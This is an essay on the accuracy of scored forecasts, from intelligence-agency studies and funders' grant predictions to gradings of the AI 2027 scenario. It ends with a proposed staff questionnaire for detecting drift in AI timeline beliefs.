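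In another experiment, Friedman asked some officials for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. He did this with 280 questions. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. An organization that only asks its staff how likely the planning scenario is may therefore get an inflated number, even if planning around the scenario hasn't changed anyone's beliefs. It could ask half the staff for the chance that the scenario *won't* happen, or have everyone divide 100% among several scenarios.

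### Why the two studies disagree

Each Canadian forecast was finished work, drafted by a specialist in the region who usually consulted other experts and needed a manager's approval. Friedman's officials answered a survey, and he presents the results as a measure of their intuitions rather than of the decisions they make at work.

The two studies also used different questions. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, so they could stay vague about events they couldn't judge, and vague forecasts were mostly left out of the main results. Friedman's officials had to commit to an answer on every statement he gave them. Nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the gap between 0.074 and 0.280 comes from careful review and how much from the questions. Finding out would require asking the same people the same questions twice, once for a quick answer and once for a reviewed one.

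The two studies lead to opposite corrections. A forecast of 90% should become 100% based on the Canadian record, but Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% as closer to 60%. An AI safety organization can't apply either correction without knowing which group of forecasters its staff resemble, and Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the Canadian adjustment before studying their own forecasts.

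A probability that someone gives for short timelines in a meeting is probably more like one of Friedman's survey answers than a Canadian forecast. A probability in a strategy memo that colleagues have spent a week criticizing is more like a Canadian forecast, but only if some of those colleagues doubt the planning assumption. Friedman notes that discussion among people with similar views can make errors worse. Even a record as good as the Canadian one would be weak evidence of accuracy on a five-year scenario, since the Canadian forecasts covered about a year at most.

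### The tournament and the classified market

The United States ran two large experiments in scored forecasting, both starting in 2010. In one, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams of researchers to compete in a tournament forecasting world events, which lasted until 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes its success to training its volunteers to avoid common biases and use base rates, putting them into teams, and giving more weight to its superforecasters. *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a summary by the project's researchers published by Good Authority, reports that controlled experiments gave evidence that the training and the teams helped.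 People who answered more questions and spent longer thinking about them also did better.

These volunteers were still somewhat overconfident as a group. Friedman reports that events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. (Anyone comparing the project's scores with the Canadian ones should halve them first. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), one of its papers, uses a Brier score that counts the error on both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2.)

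The other experiment was a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network. Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money. If a share pays 1 point when an event happens, a price of 0.6 points implies a 60% chance of that event. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market with ordinary analysis in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 respected intelligence reports as questions on the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average and the reports' by 0.416. The market had newer information, but the reports' average error was still higher, at 0.394, when the analysts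 took later events into account.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the readers had not really measured the reports. Before opening each one, they had given their own forecast on the same question, and it probably influenced what they thought the report implied. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.52. Across the five readers, accuracy on their own forecasts almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the "report" forecasts. Mandel also calculated how the readers' own forecasts had done:

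| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Individual analysts did about as well as the crowd, and perhaps slightly better once they had read the report, though the difference could be chance. Stastny and Lehner acknowledged that their readers' own views influenced the estimates, but they thought the effect was small. I think Mandel has the stronger argument, because a correlation of 0.52 is not small. His reanalysis shows that this study can't settle whether the reports were as good as the market.

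The prediction market's probabilities were often too high. Of 15 events given a 60% to 80% chance, only four occurred. Readers' estimates of the probabilities in the reports were also too high, with only eight of 24 events in that range occurring. Pooling the views of thousands of people from the same community did not remove an error that many of them shared, and an AI safety organization that averages its staff's forecasts should expect the same.

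### Why the agencies stopped

The market closed in 2020, when its funding ran out. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The National Intelligence Council had taken charge of it for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent system wasn't a research agency's job. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the tournament's polling methods in finished reports.

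Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent, and inferred from their answers what had prevented this. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic politics: analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for promoting them. Fourteen mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two thought the tools were too hard to use. One analyst who never used the market had assumed it was for people "who did not have an actual job". Many of the interviewees had worked with forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic than their colleagues.

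Some of the resistance came from fear of the record. One interviewee thought mid-level managers would dread a system that recorded where they had been wrong. Mandel and Barnes think the Canadian analysts were careful because they had to answer for their forecasts, so the accountability people fear may also be part of why a log works.

Another interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true of many foreign policy decisions, but the difference matters to the imaginary organization that plans for short timelines. If the stakes stayed the same and its credence in the short scenario rose from 20% to 40%, that scenario's decision weight would rise from 60% to 80%. At a credence of 60%, the weight would be 90%, leaving very little effort for anything else.

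The dislike of numeric probabilities is much older than the market. *The Intelligence Community's Struggle to Express Analytic Uncertainty in the 1970s* (Marchio, 2014) quotes a 1973 memo in which Andrew Marshall, a National Security Council official, told agency heads that their ways of conveying uncertainty were "unsatisfactory". The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numeric probabilities in 1976. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts found the numbers hard to calculate and worried that they would mislead readers.

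Britain's intelligence community has a crowd-forecasting programme called Cosmic Bazaar, which Samotin and colleagues recommended studying to see how a different design affects adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, asked ODNI to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. The memo attributed much of the earlier failure to internal politics. It also criticised the tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and resolve over those that mattered to policy, and proposed that decision-makers help write the next set. It is unclear whether ODNI acted on these recommendations. Friedman wrote in 2025 that most national security bureaucracies still did not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct their biases.

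A small AI safety organization avoids most of these obstacles. Its director can start a forecast log next week without dedicated funding or legislation, much as Barnes did in his own division. But the director probably chose the planning scenario, and would be sponsoring a record that might count against it.

### Analysts' objections and the replies

Some analysts think scoring forecasts is a mistake in principle. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), Lehner, Michelson and Adelman collected the objections they kept hearing and tried to answer them.

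Analysts told Lehner and colleagues that scoring was impossible because reports rarely make definite forecasts. In response, Lehner and colleagues had several people read a report and write down the probability it seemed to imply. For one forecast, that outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, five readers gave figures between 70% and 85%, which is close enough to use. If readers disagree wildly, the forecast had little definite meaning. Analysts also said that nobody can be sure what really happened. Lehner and colleagues accept that judges will make mistakes, but argue that averages remain informative if the judges don't know what the forecast was. On the Iraq question, one expert judged the forecast false and a second could not answer.

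Another objection is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes a good forecast look wrong. Lehner and colleagues proposed measuring this effect by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that clearly influenced events with the accuracy of those that clearly didn't. An AI safety organization can largely avoid the problem by logging forecasts of events it has little power over, such as benchmark results, but not when it forecasts the success of its own campaigns.

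Analysts also doubted that accuracy was the right goal. One objection was that useful warnings often concern unlikely events, which mostly don't happen. Scoring can handle such warnings if the analyst gives the event a low probability. Others said that the world is too complicated to forecast, or that reviewers should judge the reasoning and not the result. Lehner and colleagues replied that the harder accuracy is to judge, the easier it is for experts to overrate themselves. They cite Tetlock's finding that political experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what happened than they had been, an error that a dated log at least prevents.

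They expected to find that intelligence analysts had a "robust illusion" of accuracy. Then they scored 144 forecasts from ten published products, including two declassified National Intelligence Estimates, and found them reasonably calibrated and only a little overconfident. Of 34 events that readers took to be about 80% likely, 28 happened. Lehner and colleagues reported that this was inconsistent with their hypothesis. (They may have conceded too much, since they measured how accurate the forecasts were and not how accurate the analysts believed them to be.)

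They did agree with the critics that when a report confidently predicts a war that doesn't happen, a calibration score explains very little about what went wrong, and someone needs to review the reasoning. This limit matters a great deal for scenario capture, because scores describe collections of forecasts and a planning assumption is a single belief.

### Has a log ever exposed an entrenched assumption?

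These studies show that scoring can measure average accuracy, and that training and teamwork can improve it. None of them describes anyone using a forecast log to discover that an agency had come to believe its own assumption.

The closest thing to an exception is a study by Nicholas Miller, which Friedman summarises. Miller scored 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were badly overconfident at first and improved over time. So scoring forecasts on one subject separately can reveal a persistent error. But Miller scored the estimates in retrospect, and the agencies were not using his scores to correct themselves.

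The Canadian log was not designed to reveal an entrenched assumption, and probably would not have. Suppose its analysts had held a mistaken belief about one country, and 15 of the 1,514 forecasts depended on it. If they had given all 15 events a 90% chance and none had happened, the overall Brier score would have risen from 0.074 to about 0.081, too little for anyone to notice. If someone had labelled those 15 forecasts with the assumption behind them, the failure would have been obvious. An AI safety organization can do this with little effort by adding a column to its forecast log for the planning assumption each forecast relies on, and scoring the forecasts under each assumption separately.

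Labels would not help with judgments that are never logged. Mandel and Barnes left out explanations and conditional forecasts, which together made up 40% of what the analysts wrote, and entrenched assumptions are likely to be found there. The central claim about Iraq in 2002, that it had rebuilt its nuclear programme, was about the present, so a log of forecasts would not have included it. Analysts would have had to derive a checkable forecast from it, such as the chance that inspectors, if they returned, would find a working centrifuge site within three months. They would also have had to record that probability before anyone could explain an empty site as proof of good concealment.

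In Stastny and Lehner's data, readers usually moved their own forecasts towards a report's conclusion after reading it, and these changes made them less accurate slightly more often than more accurate. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the conclusion, and 32 of those changes improved accuracy. The sample is small and comes from only five people, but it suggests that a report can contain good evidence against its own forecast, and that someone who didn't write it may be able to see this. An organization could give an outsider the research behind its strategy, ask for a probability before and after reading, and look closely at any case where the outsider moved away from the plan after reading.

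## What scored forecasts have shown at funders and AI forecasting groups

Open Philanthropy staff started writing down numerical forecasts about their grants in early 2016, according to the organization's *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the fullest account of their results. By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had scored 743 of those as true or false, marked 115 "not assessed", and not yet scored the remaining 487.

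Open Philanthropy staff had a Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, though on very different questions. The staff's weakness was discrimination, where they scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organization's internal guide to forecasting, thought people could probably become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know. He thought discrimination takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

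The forecasters were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they rated above 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, and Prieto advised colleagues to lower such forecasts. There were only eight of these forecasts, but if five came true, a calibrated forecaster who said 95% each time would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, unless several of the eight concerned the same grant.

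Accuracy didn't vary much with how far ahead people were forecasting, but this may not mean that five-year scenarios are as reliable as shorter ones. Staff chose their own questions, and Prieto suspected that they avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. The results also exclude 487 overdue predictions, and nobody knows whether these would have been more or less accurate than the rest. Most belonged to active grants, whose predictions staff usually scored when the grant came up for renewal.

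In his slides, Prieto reported that staff predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. Some staff saw little value in writing predictions unconnected to decisions. Having outsiders write and score the questions would have raised confidentiality problems and might have annoyed grantees. Prieto also wondered whether staff should spend less time on predictions about individual grants and more on broad strategic questions.

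Only that last change would matter for scenario capture. Suppose a funder forecasts that a grantee will hire two researchers within a year. The hires are about equally likely whether transformative AI is five years away or thirty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A funder could get hundreds of such forecasts right and learn almost nothing about whether its planning scenario is right.

No later accuracy figures seem to be public. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. It closed its fund for outside forecasting work in March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

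### What GiveWell learned from the forecasts it couldn't score

GiveWell recommends grants to charities, mostly in global health. In 2023 its staff collected 660 forecasts they had made since 2021, of which 198 had resolved. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a mild form of the usual overconfidence. Events that staff thought unlikely happened a little more often than they had forecast, and likely ones happened a little less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and a quarter of those events happened.

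Staff learned more from some of the other forecasts. In January 2022 GiveWell funded a programme that supplies chlorine dispensers for drinking water. Staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April 2023 they had not updated the estimate, because they didn't have enough new data. Other forecasts about GiveWell's own future analyses had the same problem. Looking at the whole set, staff realised that they and the organizations they fund often underestimated how long work would take.

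In this small example, many people had assumed that schedules would hold, and the pattern became clear only when someone compared the forecasts in the log. Part of the evidence was in unresolved forecasts, which a scorer would normally leave out. An AI safety organization should therefore review its unresolved forecasts too and ask what went wrong with them. It should expect that conversation to be harder than GiveWell's, because GiveWell's researchers could admit that their schedules were optimistic without questioning the organization's purpose.

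GiveWell decided to repeat the analysis every year and to train its researchers in forecasting. It started a staff tournament on subjects such as elections and celebrity couples. It also began posting some of its grant forecasts on Metaculus, where commenters competed for $2,250 in prizes. GiveWell later said the commenters had brought in new kinds of information and criticised its approach. It is unclear whether any of this has made the forecasts more accurate.

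### A year of AI forecasts

The best recent evidence on forecasts about AI itself is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers. In it, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The participants had much in common with the staff of an AI safety organization. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

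The first five rows of the table are benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, which changed two of the starting values a lot.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
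| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. It was further off on Cybench, partly because some participants thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. On FrontierMath, the median was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 was announced and about 10% above it afterward. These errors partly cancelled, which made the overall forecast look more accurate than it was.

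They did worse on AI's real-world effects. They underestimated revenue by about half, and the survey's low starting figure explains only some of that error. That figure, $4.7 billion, included an August 2024 number for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Participants also expected public concern to rise much more than it did.

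The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Participants' median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Scored as one person's forecasts, the medians get a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anybody by. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

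About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of those ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. But the share ranged from 87% for SWE-Bench Verified to 58% for revenue, and seven questions are too few for the average to be strong evidence of good calibration.

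The most useful result for an organization worried about its planning scenario is a comparison in an Epoch AI footnote between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, with an average score of +0.059 against −0.014, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

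Forecasters who expected human-level AI sooner tended to expect higher benchmark scores, which presumably made them more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-Bench Verified. But much of the disagreement about timelines has other sources. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil differ a great deal on when AGI will arrive, and an important reason is that they disagree about how much can be inferred from a high benchmark score. Both could make the same forecast for FrontierMath, see it come true, and still disagree about timelines.

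If the imaginary organization gave its short-timeline scenario a 20% chance at the start of 2025, these benchmark results alone should have left that estimate at roughly 20%, because people with longer timelines had expected much of the same improvement.

Lifland, who ran the 2026 edition of the survey, draws a similar lesson in a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He found it informative that the two groups performed alike. But he worried that, with so few questions, people were reading too much into the leaderboard, where well-known AI safety researchers came second and third. He said the survey was meant to show how fast AI was moving relative to expectations and who was forecasting well, not to guide important decisions directly. The post itself, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, is harsher. It estimates that effective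 altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that nobody can point to decisions that demonstrably improved as a result. The Open Philanthropy and GiveWell reviews don't answer that complaint, because they measured accuracy and didn't trace any changed grant back to a score.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd included his own forecasts from March 2025, which also underestimated progress.

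Todd's comparison is a reason not to treat every move towards shorter timelines as a sign of capture. Over those 18 months, an organization that pulled its staff's forecasts towards the superforecasters' would have made them less accurate. This doesn't show that company leaders are right about the next decade. They have products to sell, and they would probably have said something similar in a period when progress was slow.

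### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario can be graded more directly than a survey of opinions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story of AI development with many numbers in it. Early in 2026 they checked the part of the story set in 2025. The method in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) has four steps:

1. Write a concrete trajectory for how AI will develop.
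2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on that trajectory and, if they are, estimate how fast reality is moving along it.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The third step gives the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a milestone that the scenario puts six months after publication takes twelve months, progress is running at half the scenario's pace. The graders put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

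The figure of 65% depends on how the graders averaged. They had 15 numerical predictions, and seven of those were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. When they grouped the predictions by subject and then combined the groups, they got between 58% and 66%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had a sensible reason for preferring the lower, less flattering range. They think most of the uncertainty about timelines is about how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI system, and less of it is about how much computing power there will be.

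The choice still matters. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, those events would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic with 84% gives roughly May 2027 to July 2028. (The graders thought growth in computing power and staff would slow, and so moved their own dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

Individual measures raised similar problems. METR's estimate of how long a coding task AI can complete was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. The pace was only 0.66 when measured against the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error. *Uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was well behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how high uplift was when the scenario began. A single pace figure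 can't distinguish a wrong starting point from slow progress.

In August they graded the scenario again and got roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. AI may have sped up since February, but they had also changed the set of questions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the worst misses, a forecast of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%. They also removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and left out a prediction about China for lack of data. Dropping expired questions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it prevents a direct comparison with the earlier figure. An organization that revises its list should score both the old and the new version at least once.

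Grading one's own scenario leaves a lot of room for judgment, even for a group as open about its errors as the AI Futures Project. One prediction was that chatbots would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly prompted it, and the group left the verdict unclear. The group called another successful prediction easy because it was already true when they published it. They also acknowledged that the race between the leading American companies was closer than they had predicted. The grading has no rule, fixed in advance, for how much each of these results should count.

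The 65% figure compares the pace of real events with a story that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote to move faster than their median forecasts. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them put the story at roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He should therefore have expected reality to be slower than the story, so a pace below 100% was no reason by itself for him to push his forecast later. The result also can't be compared with a rival's, since there doesn't seem to be an equally detailed slow scenario from April 2025.

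In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration, the most distinctive part of the *AI 2027* scenario, was five months ahead of schedule. They moved their forecasts sharply earlier.

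This estimate is much better evidence about short timelines than another benchmark score, since people who expect slow progress mostly doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research soon. But it is one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The low end would shrink the five-month lead and might erase it. An organization that changes its views because of this estimate should record that it did, and by how much, so that it can revisit the change if METR revises the number.

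### Other people's grades

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027*, with varying results. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that reality was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was then about six months old, so a one-month delay would mean progress at over 80% of the scenario's pace, faster than the 65% its own authors found a few months later.

The most systematic outside attempt is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg who works on AI adoption and has no connection to the scenario. By April he had sorted 53 predictions:

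| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

He reported that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were emerging or untestable would raise this to 27 of 31 (87%), and someone arguing about timelines could correctly cite either figure. He also wrote that most of the capability predictions were running behind while those about security and government were early, although only four of the 53 have the status "behind". His tracker has a page for each prediction, with evidence on both sides and a note on what would change the verdict, which is a good model for an internal log. The tracker is less independent than it looks, because he calibrates some verdicts against the AI Futures Project's own grading and says he hopes the record will create a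 sense of urgency.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had more reason to be critical, because its forecasters had worked on the timelines research for *AI 2027* and had expected slower progress than its authors did. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of these forecasters listed "unnerving" parallels with the story. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at hacking as a side effect of getting better at code, much as the scenario describes. Other matches were looser. In the story, the government's fears lead a company to sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers", and the forecaster compared this to the Pentagon's decision to label the whole of Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nobody had said beforehand that such an event would count as a match. The forecaster admitted that he couldn't measure how many of the story's details had come true, and he moved his median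 for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

That is a fairly restrained response to a vivid set of coincidences, and an organization can compare its own response with it. If its staff read the same news and moved their forecasts by five years, they should be able to name the evidence that FutureSearch lacked or undervalued.

Graders of "Situational Awareness" had similar trouble deciding what counts as a miss. In that 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Jamie Harris, in *How did Leo do?* (2026), called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected an AI company to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure Harris could find in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, didn't seem so bad. Harris agreed that the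 rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording.

Another reader built a running scorecard in response. The reader rated three predictions as on track, covering AI capabilities, the growth of computing and the scale of investment. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027. The reader marked one prediction wrong, that openly available models would fade, because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best American ones. A simple count of verdicts gives that miss no extra weight, even though Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended heavily on the prediction. He wanted American companies to protect their secrets to keep a lasting lead.

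Kokotajlo's older record has a similar weakness. Many people trust his forecasts mainly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Nardo (2026) checked it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical forecasts had held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts had not. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extending trend lines is much less reliable in those areas.

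An AI safety organization's plan usually includes claims about both AI progress and how governments will behave. It might assume that AI will automate research by 2028 and that governments will respond only after a disaster. A good record of forecasting AI progress is no reason to trust the staff's views on how governments behave.

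## Asking staff for their probabilities again at fixed intervals

Staff can't score a five-year forecast until the five years are up, but they can give their probabilities again every few months to check whether their belief in it is changing. The answers may be wrong every time, but they still show whose estimate changed, when, and by how much. This is enough to tell whether the group's overall estimate shifted because people changed their minds or because staff joined and left. It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds because of new evidence or drifted without it, and doing so usually requires some help from outsiders.

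### The questionnaire

The imaginary organization that plans for transformative AI within five years could ask its staff three questions:

1. How likely is it that transformative AI, as defined below, will exist by 31 December 2031?
2. What share of our effort should go into preparing for that?
3. If your first answer has changed since last time, what changed it, and by how many points?

Everyone answers in private before any discussion, and someone outside the leadership stores the answers by person.

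The first question includes a date because "within five years" means a later deadline each time it is asked. After two uneventful years, someone could sensibly lower their probability of arrival by 2031 and still give 20% for the next five years. The question should also specify what to assume about governments and companies. The AI Futures Project didn't settle this for its own forecasts until August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that some of them had been assuming no deliberate slowdowns, although their supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for them. They now forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. An organization that finds a fault like this should ask the old and new versions of the question together once, or it won't know how much of the next change in answers came from the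 wording.

The wording of a question can matter a great deal. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two attempts to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff used emoji to report how much faster the latest model made them, and the figure reached 12 times in October 2026. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI rather than an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, which Tadepalli calculates is equal to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The companies and the baselines differ, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But Tadepalli suspects that people who say "12 times" would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

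Asking staff privately keeps the first confident speaker from influencing everyone else's probabilities. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again in the next round. The first round is the most useful for detecting scenario capture, because by the last round the answers have usually moved closer together, and it is hard to tell whether that came more from good arguments or from reluctance to disagree with the group.

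People can also defer to colleagues before they answer the questionnaire. In August, Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for AI's effect on coding than his reading of the survey data suggested, partly because he respected the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. That may well have improved his forecast, but it makes his agreement with Lifland weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. An organization could ask each person for two probabilities, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that takes colleagues' views into account.

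The second question, about effort, is meant to keep staff from mixing a scenario's weight in decisions into their credence. The organization can also compare the two answers. By its original reasoning, a 60% credence would call for 90% of the effort. If staff now answer 60% to both questions, they have either changed their minds about the stakes or started to confuse the two numbers.

The third question is easy to skip, but its answer is hard to reconstruct later. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland lists his old forecasts with the reasons for each change. His median for AGI went from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024. He writes that he has forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. This influence is a little different from scenario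 capture, because those people may have had good arguments. Only a note made at the time could have shown whether they did.

A good reason for changing a probability should refer to something the person learned since their last answer. If they already knew it then, that answer should have accounted for it, and counting it again would be a mistake. But if they overlooked or underrated it, they should write that down.

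### Showing people their old answers

Staff who see last year's answer of 20% before giving a new one may write 22% to look consistent, which would hide a real change of mind. Staff who don't see it give answers that are fresher but noisier. In the LessWrong comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one reader compared their timelines with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, corrected the comparison after looking at their own numbers more closely, and remarked that their views weren't very stable on reflection. That reader follows the subject closely, and most staff's views will probably be less stable.

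Hiding old answers also leaves people to rely on memory, and the political experts Tetlock studied remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

A sensible compromise is to ask for a new probability without showing the old one, save the reply, then reveal the old answer and let the person revise. Suppose someone writes 45%, learns that they wrote 20% last year, can't think of anything that happened in between to justify the difference, and settles on 25%. Both they and the organization have found a possible case of drift. If they instead keep the 45% and list three things they have learned, colleagues can debate those. This order is a reasonable guess at good practice, but nobody seems to have tested it against scenario capture. It will work less well for people who publish their forecasts and remember them.

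The organization can measure the noise by asking everyone the same question twice within two weeks, when little has happened. If the typical random error in one answer is 5 percentage points, the difference between two answers from the same person will have a typical error of about 7 points (5 × √2). One person's rise from 20% to 27% is then very weak evidence that their view has changed. The average of ten people's changes would have a typical error of about 2 points, provided their errors are independent.

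### Why one series can't prove drift

A rational forecaster's expected future credence equals their present one. The average expected change is therefore zero, but the direction of the next change can still be predictable. For example, someone who expects a breakthrough at some unknown time can lower their credence slightly each month without one and raise it sharply when it comes, so eleven falls in a row can be rational.

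The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test from this principle that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof is short. For one change from p to q, the difference between the two is

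(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q is equal to p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

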